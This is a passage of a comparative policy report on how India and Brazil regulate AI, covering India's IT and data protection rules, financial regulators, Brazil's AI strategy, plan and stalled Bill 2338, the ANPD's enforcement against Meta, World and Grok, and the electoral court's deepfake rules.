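The government argues that 36 hours is too long to wait once a post has gone viral. This is persuasive for intimate images, because most of the harm happens early and the victim is usually the one who complains. It is weaker for political speech, because the official sending the notice may work for the government being criticised. Since November 2025 a senior official has had to review these notices every month, but a monthly review is too late for a post about this week's news. The evidence of excessive removal is strongest for the automated blocking rule, and there is little so far for the labelling duties.

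In *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), dated 30 March, MeitY proposed requiring intermediaries to follow its written advisories, codes of practice and guidelines as part of their due diligence. Each document would have to state its legal basis and be consistent with the IT Act. The change would fix the main weakness of the March 2024 advisory, which had no clear legal power behind it. It would also let MeitY make soft law binding on platforms by issuing a letter, but only to carry out duties already in the rules. An official said in August that MeitY might bring this part into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

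### A data protection law without a working board

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to AI whenever a company trains or runs a system on digital personal data. It does not cover data that people have made public themselves, and it lets the government exempt state bodies. Companies will need consent or another ground listed in the Act to use the data. If they are likely to use it for a decision about someone, they must ensure it is accurate, complete and consistent. A bank could therefore breach the Act by refusing a loan because of an outdated debt record. The Act does not give the applicant a right to an explanation or to a decision by a human, and a model that used accurate data unfairly could still comply.

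India's data protection law comes closest to regulating algorithms in the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules of November 2025. The relevant provisions apply to "significant data fiduciaries", large or risky data holders that the government designates. Each year, such a company must assess the effects of its data processing, commission an audit, and report the main findings to the Data Protection Board of India. It must also exercise due diligence to verify that its algorithmic software is not likely to endanger people's rights. The rules do not specify a test or an acceptable level of risk, so much will depend on the company's own check until the Board decides some cases.

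The government is bringing the law into force in three stages:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The provisions that create the Board and govern appointments to it |
| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent |
| May 2027 | Most duties of companies, the rights of individuals, and most of the Board's powers to inquire and fine |

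The Act's best-known penalty, a maximum of 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion), applies to failures to keep data secure. The limit is 150 crore for breaches of the extra duties on significant data fiduciaries, including the algorithm check. The Act will strengthen sanctions but weaken redress for victims. Fines go to the government, the Act gives victims no compensation, and in May 2027 it will repeal section 43A of the IT Act, which now lets people claim compensation from a company that was negligent with sensitive data.

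The Board has existed in law since November 2025 but has no members. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, and an official confirmed that the appointments were still not final on 14 November (Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026)). That same week the government opened registration for consent managers. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that companies with a net worth of at least 2 crore rupees can apply through a new portal, and that the Board will assess the applications. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asks whether the Board is ready for them, which it can't be until it has members.

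Courts have meanwhile begun to refer litigants to the Board (Chaudhary, 2026, *India's Data Protection Board*). This leaves litigants worse off than if the law had never created the Board, because a judge can decline to hear a complaint on the ground that a specialised body exists.

The Board has not fined anyone, partly because of its vacancies and partly because most of the duties it is to enforce do not begin until May 2027. Even a fully staffed Board would have had almost nothing to punish in 2026. If the seats are still empty when those duties begin, India will be a clear case of a missing power, because nobody will be able to impose the large penalties in the statute.

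Appointing members will not settle the doubts about the Board's independence from the government that Siddiqui (2026) raises in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?* The central government appoints members for two years and may reappoint them, so a member who wants a second term has a reason not to upset it. The Board also needs a complaint, a data breach report, a government reference or a court's direction before it can open an inquiry. This works better for data leaks than for biased algorithms, whose victims may not know they have grounds to complain.

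### Finance: one binding clause and 26 recommendations

Financial regulators already have inspectors and penalties, so they are missing fewer of the five elements. In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market, added a clause on AI to its regulations. The clause makes a regulated firm that uses AI solely responsible for the privacy and security of investors' data, for the output it relies on, and for compliance with the law, regardless of how much AI it uses or whether it built or bought the tool.

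The clause makes firms answerable for the AI they use. If a broker's chatbot gives a client unlawful advice, the broker cannot defend itself before SEBI by blaming the software company, though it may still sue that company under their contract. SEBI can inspect the broker, fine it or suspend its registration. Since 2019 it has also required brokers, exchanges and mutual funds to report the AI systems they use, which gives it some information about where AI is in use. The clause relies on other rules, such as the duty to give suitable advice, to define a bad output, and it adds no measure of fairness. In June 2025 SEBI proposed more detailed guidelines on testing, senior oversight and disclosure to clients, but they appeared in a consultation paper, which is not binding. No SEBI penalty under the AI clause has come to light.

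The Reserve Bank's main text on AI, an August 2025 report, is advisory. The bank's committee on the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI), led by Pushpak Bhattacharyya of IIT Bombay, wrote the report, and the national Guidelines took their seven principles from it. Its 26 recommendations include an AI policy approved by each lender's board, an inventory of AI systems, audits, incident reporting, and telling customers when they are dealing with AI. The Reserve Bank had surveyed 612 banks and other supervised firms and found that only 127 were using or developing AI.

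A bank can ignore the report without breaking any rule. The Reserve Bank could make the report's 26 recommendations binding by issuing directions under the banking statutes, and it enforces such directions through inspections and fines. It is unclear whether it issued directions on any of the recommendations in 2026, and no fine for a lender's use of AI is publicly known.

Some of the Reserve Bank's general rules do apply to AI. Under its 2023 directions on outsourced technology, a bank remains responsible for work it hands to a supplier, which has much the same effect as SEBI's clause. Under its digital lending rules of May 2025, apps that match a borrower with several lenders must treat similarly placed borrowers consistently, and the matching method must be documented. This fairness duty is narrow, but an inspector can check it. It covers which offers the borrower sees, but not how a lender's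 model should balance wrongful refusals across groups.

Insurance has a comparable safeguard that applies whether or not a system is called AI. Under a 2024 circular from the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India, a health insurer cannot reject a claim without the approval of an internal review committee, even if software recommends the rejection. The insurer must also tell the customer which policy terms it relied on. The committee protects customers only if its members review each case, which they cannot do if they approve hundreds of recommendations in an afternoon.

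## Brazil's AI strategy and its stalled AI bill

Brazil's national AI strategy is older and vaguer than India's Guidelines, but Brazil has come closer than India to passing a general AI law. In December 2024 the Senate passed a bill that would turn many of the usual principles into duties backed by fines. Two years later the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, had still not voted on it.

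### The strategy of 2021

The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation issued the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA in Portuguese) by ministerial order in April 2021, after a public consultation. The strategy took its ethical principles from the OECD. It has nine axes, three of which apply to every field: legislation, regulation and ethical use; governance; and international aspects. The other six are education, workforce training, research and entrepreneurship, use in industry, use in government, and public security.

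Under these axes the ministry listed 73 actions, many of which begin with verbs such as "stimulate" or "promote". It wrote them as infinitives with no subject, so it is often unclear whether the ministry, another department, a state government or a company is responsible. The action that came close to a rule would have public bodies require bidders for government contracts to offer products compatible with ethical AI, such as face recognition software with a false positive rate below a certain threshold. But the ministry did not specify the threshold. If it had, and a procurement rule had made the threshold binding, an auditor could have checked any contract against it.

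The strategy has no budget of its own and very few targets. One target, using AI in at least 12 federal services by 2022, came from the government's existing plan for digital services. The ministerial order made the ministry responsible for ranking, carrying out and monitoring the strategy's actions, but it could not give the ministry authority over other departments.

The Federal Court of Accounts, which audits federal bodies, reviewed the strategy in 2022 and criticised its lack of measurable objectives and indicators. Walter Gaspar and Yasmin Curzi de Mendonça, researchers at the law school FGV Direito Rio, had reached a similar conclusion soon after the strategy was published, in a paper whose title translates as "AI in Brazil still needs a strategy". The auditors could fault the ministry for poor planning, but they could not find anyone in breach of the strategy because it set no requirements.

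### The 2024 plan: money, with little of it for oversight

In July 2024 the government presented a second document, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan for 2024 to 2028 (PBIA). The national science council drafted it at the request of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It addresses part of the auditors' criticism by setting funding amounts and targets for its actions.

| Part of the plan | Billion reais |
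|---|---|
| AI for business innovation | 13.79 |
| Computing infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 |
| AI in public services | 1.76 |
| Training and public awareness | 1.15 |
| Actions with immediate impact | 0.44 |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 |
| Total | 23.03 |

Regulation and governance receive less than 0.5% of the plan's 23 billion. Writing rules costs much less than building a supercomputer, and more than half of the total consists of loans, so the small share doesn't prove neglect. The governance money is meant for guides, studies and a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI. The plan added resources to the strategy but no duties, because a spending plan cannot oblige a company to open its records to that centre.

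### How Bill 2338/2023 would work

In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies passed Bill 21/2020, which would have written broad AI principles into law without penalties. Much of the private sector favoured that model at the time, according to Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. The Senate asked for a new text from a committee of jurists, which proposed duties that increase with a system's risk. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced this text as Bill 2338 in May 2023. Zanatta and Rielli belong to Data Privacy Brasil, a research group that helped with the drafting and campaigned for the bill, so their account is well informed but partisan.

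The bill follows the European Union's AI Act in sorting systems by risk, as the law firm Covington notes in *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024). In the version that a Senate committee approved on 5 December 2024, five days before the full Senate voted, the prohibited uses include:

- systems that induce people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or rights, including by exploiting a vulnerability;
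- predicting from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime;
- general scoring of citizens by public authorities to decide who gets services, where this is illegitimate or disproportionate;
- making or spreading child sexual abuse material;
- autonomous weapons;
- real-time remote biometric identification in public places.

The last ban has wide exceptions. Police could still use the technology to investigate crimes with a judge's permission, to find missing people, and to carry out arrest warrants.

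Besides the banned uses, the bill lists twelve high-risk ones, covering recruitment and dismissal, student selection, access to essential public and private services, emergency calls, medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles, border control, and several uses by courts and police. Anyone who puts such a system on the market must first assess its effects on fundamental rights. Companies may choose their own method, but the assessment must cover risks, benefits, countermeasures and how well those countermeasures work. They must also publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets. Later regulations would determine when a company has to give the full assessment to a regulator.

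The bill gives everyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with one, as well as rights to privacy and to the correction of unlawful bias. People affected by a high-risk system may also demand an explanation, contest the result, and have a human review it. However, trade secrets can narrow the explanation, and companies need only uphold these additional rights as far as the "state of the art" allows.

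The AI bill's maximum fine is 50 million reais (about US$9 million) or 2% of turnover, according to Marcasur's *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate*, a summary by the law firm Dannemann Siemsen. Brazil's data protection law sets fines of up to 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per infraction. If the AI bill works the same way, the cap applies once a company's revenue passes 2.5 billion reais, and the largest fine for a company with revenue of 25 billion would be 0.2% of that revenue.

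### The bill against the five elements of enforcement

| Element | Strategy of 2021 | Bill 2338 in the Senate's version |
|---|---|---|
| A specific duty | Encouragement, with almost no measures | Bans, impact assessments, duties to explain and review |
| A named party | Rarely | The developer, the distributor, and the organisation that uses the system |
| A body that can investigate | None | Sectoral regulators, and the data protection authority (ANPD) where there is no regulator |
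| A sanction | None | Fines |
| A remedy | None | Explanation, challenge, human review and damages |

The bill would supply all five elements but leave much to later rules, including whether the bank's loan-approval software is high-risk. Pacheco's original text listed credit scoring as high-risk. The committee's list does not mention it, though a regulator might treat a loan as an essential private service. If the regulator did not, a rejected applicant could find out that software was involved but could not use this bill to demand an explanation or a human review. Companies "may" carry out a preliminary assessment of their system's risk class, so the bank would often be the first to judge whether its software is high-risk, but it could also skip the assessment.

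The bill also does not choose between the competing measures of fairness. It defines indirect discrimination as a neutral-looking criterion that puts a group at a disadvantage, if the criterion is "abusive or unlawful". A bank that approved loans for 60% of men and 40% of women would therefore not breach the bill by that gap alone. Someone would have to show that the criterion behind the gap met that test, and regulators and judges would have to work out what "abusive" means for a lending model. The duty is still much firmer than anything in the strategy, because a named regulator could ask the bank to justify its criterion and fine the bank if it could not.

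### The fight over particular clauses

Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, reported that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta resisted the bill in the Senate. The committee extended its deadline five times and accepted 85 amendments, by Covington's count. Some of the opponents' demands made it into the text, and others were still delaying the bill in 2026.

Businesses did not want a powerful new AI regulator, and in mid-2024 the senators replaced the proposed single authority with a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). Existing regulators for banking, medicines, telecoms, aviation and energy would keep their fields, and the ANPD would coordinate them. Supporters accepted the compromise, arguing that a general law creates room for sectoral rules. A practical advantage is that the central bank already has inspectors who understand lending, and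 the ANPD would cover fields without a regulator, such as hiring, which India's Guidelines leave open. But the ANPD would have to coordinate agencies that are older and stronger than it is.

The Senate's version of the bill lets the authorities add uses to the high-risk list, based on how likely and how severe the harm is. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a business newspaper, warned that a law meant to bring predictability could create uncertainty if the Chamber kept the text unchanged. A company might buy hiring software and face different duties a year later. Zanatta and Rielli consider the power to update the list crucial, and describe pressure to weaken it, "possibly supported by the federal government". Without that power, Congress would have to pass a new law for every unforeseen harmful use. A transition period for newly listed uses would address much of the companies' concern while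 still letting the authorities update the list.

Unions wanted limits on mass layoffs caused by AI and a role for workers in impact assessments. The Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed both at the request of the National Confederation of Industry (CNI). Senator Marcos Rogério wanted to delete the remaining protections as well, arguing that they created excessive bureaucracy and could slow AI adoption, but Gomes refused. The surviving provision instructs the authorities to draw up guidelines with the labour ministry, which makes it soft law within a binding bill.

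Earlier versions of the bill treated risks to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what circulates online, as a reason to class an AI system as high-risk. The opposition saw this as a threat to free expression. Gomes removed some of these passages to secure a deal between government and opposition on 5 December 2024, according to Brasil de Fato. The new text leaves the use of AI in content moderation and recommendation to separate legislation. Gomes also dropped a duty on developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights before launching a product. This conceded more than the dispute about speech required, since the duty also covered harms such as discrimination and environmental damage. A commentary in Brasil de Fato the week before the deal had accused Lula's government of helping to dismantle the bill while promoting AI governance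 at the G20.

The bill's copyright clauses would require developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used in training, let rights holders refuse such use in some cases, and pay for the works they do use. Musicians, actors and journalists campaigned for these clauses, and Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres were among those who signed a letter to the senators. Rogério proposed deleting the clauses because he considered the subject too complex to settle in this bill. Technology companies argue that payment would make training in Brazil expensive and push it abroad. Supporters respond that the bill scales payment to the size of the developer, leaves the price to negotiation, and exempts non-commercial research by universities, libraries and museums. The companies' concern about relocation is plausible, because a developer can train a model anywhere and then sell it in Brazil.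 The summary requirement is weak for creators because developers may withhold commercial secrets, and a songwriter cannot claim payment for a song without knowing that a developer used it.

The dispute moved to the Chamber with the bill. In August 2026, experts and government representatives were still arguing for rules that protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). In November, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reported that the payment clause was still in the bill.

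### A regulator that senators may not create

Bill 2338 has a constitutional problem because a senator proposed it. Under article 61 of the Brazilian Constitution, only the president may propose laws that create bodies in the federal administration. The bill would set up the SIA, create a council and an expert committee, and give the ANPD new tasks. The Supreme Court has held that a president cannot cure this kind of defect by signing the law. A company facing a fine could ask the courts to strike down the regulator's powers. If the courts removed only the chapters that grant those powers, Brazil would have duties but no authority to enforce them, which is the missing-power gap that India risks with its empty data protection board.

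Lula sent Congress a separate bill to deal with this on 8 December 2025. IAB's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), a note from the national institute of lawyers, records that the SIA was already part of Bill 2338 and that the ANPD had since become a regulatory agency. The new text, Bill 6237/2025, would set up the SIA on the president's own initiative. Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* (2025) summarises the arrangement:

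- A Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence would set general guidelines and advise the president.
- The ANPD would supervise AI wherever no other regulator does. It could issue binding rules on matters such as incident reports and impact assessments, and publish a list of high-risk uses.
- Sectoral regulators would keep their fields and help to define new high-risk categories.
- Two committees would represent experts and civil society.

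The government said it had to be ready to carry out whichever model Congress chose. The two bills depend on each other. If Congress passed only the president's bill, the ANPD would have to write many of the duties itself, without the rights and bans in Bill 2338. If it passed only Bill 2338, the duties would depend on institutions that a court might annul. Deputies therefore have to reconcile two texts with different councils, and TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the president's bill among the complications that slowed Bill 2338.

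### Two years in the Chamber

The Senate passed Bill 2338 on 10 December 2024. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* reported that the senators used a symbolic vote, which leaves no record of individual positions, and that three of them spoke against the bill. TozziniFreire nevertheless calls the vote unanimous. The Chamber took five months to start work on the bill. Its president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee for 20 May 2025 with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, according to Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança* (2025). The committee held public hearings that year. Six deputies, from parties ranging from the free-market Novo to Lula's Workers' Party, requested the hearing on generative AI, copyright and information integrity, according to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript.

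Motta and Ribeiro agreed on a timetable for 2026, with the rapporteur's report on 19 May and a vote of the full Chamber on 27 May, but missed both dates. On 9 June Motta told reporters that the vote was delayed because Ribeiro had not finished the report, other bills were blocking the agenda, and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Talks with the Senate matter because any changes by the deputies would go back to the senators, who could reject them. A week later Ribeiro ruled out adding tax incentives for data centres to the AI bill, although he wanted Congress to prioritise a separate bill on them (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). By mid-July the vote had been put off until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso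 adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).

Without waiting for Ribeiro, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a narrower bill in June on the rights of consumers who deal with AI. It includes audits for discrimination and human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). On 1 October Bill 2338 was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026)). By then, regulators in sectors such as medicine and telecoms had moved ahead with their own binding rules.

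The elections explain the delay from July to October, but not the delays in 2025 or after the runoff on 25 October. The Chamber had the time and votes to pass other technology regulation. On 3 December 2026 it passed Bill 4675/25 on competition in digital markets, which now goes to the Senate. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, the bill would create a unit in Cade, the competition authority, to prepare cases on special obligations for large digital companies. Cade's existing tribunal would make the final decisions. The bill may affect companies that sell AI, but it gives no rights to people denied a job or a loan through an automated decision.

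The digital markets bill avoided several obstacles that have held up the AI bill. The executive wrote it, so the new unit raises no problem under article 61, and it extends the work of one established authority instead of coordinating many. It also avoids the argument about speech. Motta stressed that the text expressly forbids any interference in content moderation or freedom of expression (Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). The AI bill covers far more subjects, from hiring software to song royalties, and each one brings in another group with a reason to delay it.

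A new Chamber takes office in February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, bills from the Senate or the president carry over, so neither AI bill will lapse. Special committees end with the outgoing Chamber, and the new leadership will have to decide who takes over Ribeiro's unfinished report.

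## Brazil's binding rules on data, elections, courts and medicine

While the AI bill is pending in the Chamber, several Brazilian authorities already impose duties on people who use AI. The broadest duties come from the General Data Protection Law (LGPD) of 2018, which the ANPD enforces in every sector. Four other bodies have written AI rules for their own fields: the Superior Electoral Court, the National Justice Council, the Federal Council of Medicine and the telecoms regulator, Anatel. Each can punish at least some of those it regulates, a power the ministry behind the 2021 strategy lacked.

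### A right to a review, but not to a human reviewer

Article 20 of the LGPD applies when software alone makes a decision that affects a person's interests, including decisions about credit, work and consumer profiles. The law's official text, Planalto's *L13709* (2018), lets the person request a review and clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. The company may withhold trade secrets, but the ANPD may then audit the system for discrimination. A bank that refuses a loan and won't explain its software therefore risks an audit. India's data protection law gives the applicant no such rights.

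The 2018 law originally required a human to do the review. A provisional measure deleted that requirement in December 2018, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore it in 2019 with a new paragraph, which President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed on the advice of the central bank, the comptroller general and two ministries. According to the veto message, Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), human review would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit, which would affect inflation and monetary policy. Congress let the veto stand on 2 October 2019. As Serpro, the federal data-processing company, noted in *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), another machine may therefore do the review.

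The argument about start-ups was weak. The vetoed paragraph required the ANPD to consider a company's size and nature and the amount of data it processed, so the ANPD could have made the duty lighter for small firms. The argument about credit was better, because a large lender may make millions of automated decisions, but the lender would have had to review only those that customers challenged.

Without the human reviewer, the bank could respond to a challenge by running the application through the same model again. That would help an applicant whose debt record had since been corrected, but not one whom the model treated unfairly on accurate data. The article also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could have an employee sign off on every refusal without reading it and argue that a human had decided.

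The ANPD could close much of this gap by defining what counts as a review and how much human involvement takes a decision outside article 20. It asked for public comments on AI in November 2024. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026*, the ANPD's progress report (Machado and Vieira, 2026), still listed the interpretation of article 20 in August 2026 as a project carried over from the previous two-year agenda.

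### The ANPD's sanctions

The ANPD can fine a company up to 50 million reais per infraction. It can also publicise the breach, have the company block or delete the data, suspend a database or the processing for six months at a time, or ban the processing. For an AI company, an order to stop using data could cost far more than the fine. Bolsonaro vetoed the suspensions and the ban in the same message as the human review, but Congress restored them. The ANPD may suspend or ban processing only after it has imposed a lesser sanction, such as a fine, in the same case.

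Public bodies face all of these sanctions except fines, although data used solely for public security falls outside most of the law. Fines go to a fund for collective rights. People harmed by a breach can sue for damages, alone or as a group, a remedy that India's Act lacks.

The first penalties had little to do with AI. TozziniFreire's *Relatório das decisões da Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, which covers 2023 and 2024, lists several health, education and welfare departments and one company, Telekall. These cases mostly concerned security failures and missing safeguards or records. Telekall, a very small firm, had offered voters' WhatsApp contacts to political campaigns, and the ANPD fined it 14,400 reais in 2023.

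### The order against Meta

The ANPD's best-known AI case began when Meta changed its privacy policy, effective 26 June 2024, to allow it to train generative AI on information users had made public. Brazil had 102 million active Facebook users at the time. The ANPD opened an inspection on its own initiative and on 2 July ordered Meta to stop the training immediately. The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*.

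Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if it respects people's rights and reasonable expectations. *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains why the ANPD provisionally rejected Meta's use of this ground. Posts can reveal someone's religion, politics or sex life, and the LGPD does not accept legitimate interest as a ground for using such sensitive data. Even for other data, people who had shared photos with friends and family years earlier could not have expected Meta to train AI on them.

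The ANPD also objected to how Meta had handled the change. The company notified European users by email and in its apps, but Brazilians could learn of the change only by looking at its privacy pages, and then needed eight steps to reach the opt-out form. Meta also had not shown how training on children's data served the children's best interests, as the LGPD requires.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the ANPD refused, because the company had proposed safeguards without showing that they were in place or giving a date for introducing them. It gave Meta five more working days to submit a plan. Meta then suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil (Cyprus Mail, *Meta decides to suspend its generative AI tools in Brazil*, 2024). The suspension was a setback for Meta as well as for Brazilian users, since only India had more WhatsApp users than Brazil.

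The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August after accepting Meta's plan. Future of Privacy Forum lists the main terms:

- Meta would notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the new processing began.
- Users and non-users would get a direct link to a simpler form for refusing.
- Meta would replace identifying details in the data before training and guard against attempts to identify people again.
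- It could not use the data of anyone under 18.

The notices went out from 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024).

The fine is unlikely to have swayed Meta. Under the LGPD, daily fines count towards the same ceiling of 50 million reais, which Meta would have reached only after 1,000 days of non-compliance. The risk of heavier sanctions and a public dispute in one of its largest markets probably mattered more.

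Within two months, and without a new AI law, the order led Meta to provide better notices and an easier way to refuse. The ANPD left open whether legitimate interest can justify AI training at all, deferring that question to the main inspection. It was also unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' data before the order and, if so, what would happen to that data. Other developers could copy the terms Meta accepted, but they could not be sure that doing so would make their own training lawful.

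### Iris scans, Grok and the sandbox

In January 2025 the ANPD issued another preventive order, this time against Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, a digital identity project that scans people's irises to prove they are human and not AI systems. The ANPD barred the company from paying Brazilians for the scans because payment may undermine free consent, especially for people who need the money. *A Atuação da ANPD em 2025* (Palhares and Villela, 2025), a law firm's review, says the ANPD became more proactive and stricter that year.

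A year later the ANPD examined Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. A federal deputy, a consumer group, a children's rights group and an office of the presidency had complained that users could turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. ANPD (2026), a technical note by the authority's inspectors, argues that a synthetic image of an identifiable person is personal data, so generating one is data processing and X needs a legal ground for it. Under this reasoning, the LGPD covers many deepfakes without a new statute and protects people who have never used X.

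Although users request the images, the inspectors argue that the images exist only because Grok processes the photographs, and that X chose to build the tool into its network. X's own rules ban sexual images made without consent, so users could reasonably expect its software not to produce them. X had told the ANPD in an earlier inquiry that Grok's overall security risk was minimal. The inspectors contrast this with a press estimate of about one nude or sexual image a minute over 24 hours.

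The inspectors ran their own tests between 9 and 16 January, using pictures of a colleague and none of children. The results were mixed. In the first test, on Grok's own website, the chatbot generated nude images of a named person but blurred them, blocked the download and did not remove the blur when asked. The inspectors concluded that their findings fell within the ANPD's powers, but their note is a legal opinion and did not by itself penalise X. The ANPD has a separate inquiry, opened in 2024, into whether X lawfully used its users' data to train Grok.

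The ANPD widened its inquiries to other companies in mid-2026. Under a decree issued that year, it planned to write to app stores, because its inspectors had noted that some apps exist only to create or alter intimate images of other people. App stores are easier to find than the apps' developers, who may be abroad and use several names. The ANPD has also been enforcing a children's online safety law, the ECA Digital, since 17 March 2026. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide written by Brazilian lawyers, explains that the law covers chatbots and other services that children are likely to use, even if the provider's terms exclude children.

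ANPD is also more independent than India's empty Data Protection Board. A law of 25 February 2026 gives it the status of a regulatory agency, with autonomy over its decisions and finances. Its inspectors proposed AI as one of four priorities for 2026 and 2027 (ANPD, 2025). If Congress passes the pending AI bills, ANPD will also coordinate the other regulators.

On 18 March 2026 the ANPD began its regulatory sandbox for AI with three companies. Metatext is testing a security tool for autonomous AI agents, Synapse AI a system for managing railways in real time, and Prevvine a medical assistant based on language models. TozziniFreire notes that the first cycle consisted mostly of setting up the test environments and identifying problems. One finding, published in July, was that communication needed to improve between the companies and the University of São Paulo's AI centre, which is helping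 with the project. Each company is trying a different safeguard: Metatext uses synthetic data, Synapse AI replaces identifying details, and Prevvine has medical professionals assess its system.

The trial was due to end in December 2026. The ANPD could gain practical knowledge from it about anonymisation and record-keeping, two areas where, according to Chambers, the first report found room for improvement. It will learn less about article 20, because none of the three products is used to decide who gets a loan or a job. Sandbox participation is also voluntary, and companies with the most to hide have little reason to apply.

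### Deepfakes in election campaigns

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises Brazil's elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges disputes about them. It first regulated AI in February 2024, with Resolution 23.732, ahead of that year's municipal elections. A fake recording in which the mayor of Manaus seemed to insult teachers had circulated a few months earlier.

Under the resolution, a campaign that uses AI to create or alter content must say so prominently and name the technology. Logos, ordinary montages of candidates with their supporters, and improvements to sound or picture quality need no label. A campaign may use a chatbot to talk to voters if it discloses this, but the chatbot must not pretend to be the candidate or another real person. If a campaign breaks these rules, the platform or a judge must remove the content or shut down the service.

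The rules on deepfakes are stricter. Campaigns may not use synthetic audio or video that creates or changes a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies whether the person is living, dead or fictional, even if the person consented or the content is labelled. A candidate therefore may not post a realistic synthetic video of a dead party founder endorsing them, even with the family's permission.

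Politicians can lose their candidacy or, after the election, their office over a deepfake. The resolution treats a violation as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, which a 1990 statute already punished this way. That statute requires judges to weigh the seriousness of the conduct, so a mayor would probably not lose office over a crude video seen by a few hundred people. The penalty is a much stronger threat to a politician than a fine, which a well-funded campaign could treat as an advertising expense.

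The TSE had already used this sanction over disinformation. In October 2021 it removed Fernando Francischini, a state deputy in Paraná, for falsely claiming in a live broadcast on election day in 2018 that voting machines were rigged. The case did not involve AI, but it made the threat credible. It also showed that the sanction can be slow, since Francischini lost his seat three years after the broadcast.

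Platforms must also take steps to reduce the spread of plainly false claims that could damage the election. They share liability if, during the campaign, they do not immediately remove certain dangerous content, including AI content that breaks the labelling rules. India's labelling rules create no comparable liability.

The court tightened the rules for the general election of October 2026. Chambers describes a new restriction in Resolution 23.755/2026 on publishing, reposting or paying to promote certain newly made or altered AI content from 72 hours before voting until 24 hours after it ends. The reason is that a correction to a fake published the night before the vote may come too late. The restriction also limits campaigns' use of AI to answer late attacks, though they can still use ordinary video.

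Reliable national totals for AI cases and their outcomes are hard to find for either election. In 2024, single judges in more than 2,000 electoral zones heard disputes first, and many cases ended there with an order to remove a post. Counting only TSE decisions would therefore understate how often judges used the rules. It is too early to assess the heaviest sanction for 2026, because cases against winning candidates can continue for years after the vote.

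### The objections to the electoral court's reach

The main legal objection is that the TSE has written law that only Congress should write. The Elections Law lets the court issue instructions until 5 March of an election year, but they may not restrict rights or create sanctions that the statute does not contain. Banning deepfakes even when the depicted person has authorised them looks like a restriction of expression. Defenders can reply that the sanction already existed and that the court has only recognised deepfakes as a new form of an existing abuse. That reply works well for a fake bribery video meant to deceive voters, but it is less convincing for the authorised video of a dead founder, which need not deceive anyone if it is labelled.

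The court can act faster than Congress partly because its deadline is later. Under the Constitution, a statute that alters the electoral process cannot apply to an election held less than a year later, but the court can publish its instructions seven months before the vote. This let it respond to voice cloning in time for the 2024 election, when it was too late for Congress to do so. However, voters cannot remove the court's judges if they dislike the result.

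A second dispute concerned platforms' duties. Brazil's internet law of 2014 generally made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order, whereas the resolution expected them to act without one. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that part of the internet law partly unconstitutional and left the electoral court's own rules in place. The ruling considerably weakened the platforms' objection but did not reassure critics who see too much power in one place, since three of the TSE's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court. As in India, platforms that risk liability for leaving a post up also have a reason to remove lawful satire.

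### Courts, doctors and telecoms companies

The other three rules are narrower, and each relies on a different kind of authority.

| Rule | Main duty | Who owes it | Who enforces it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
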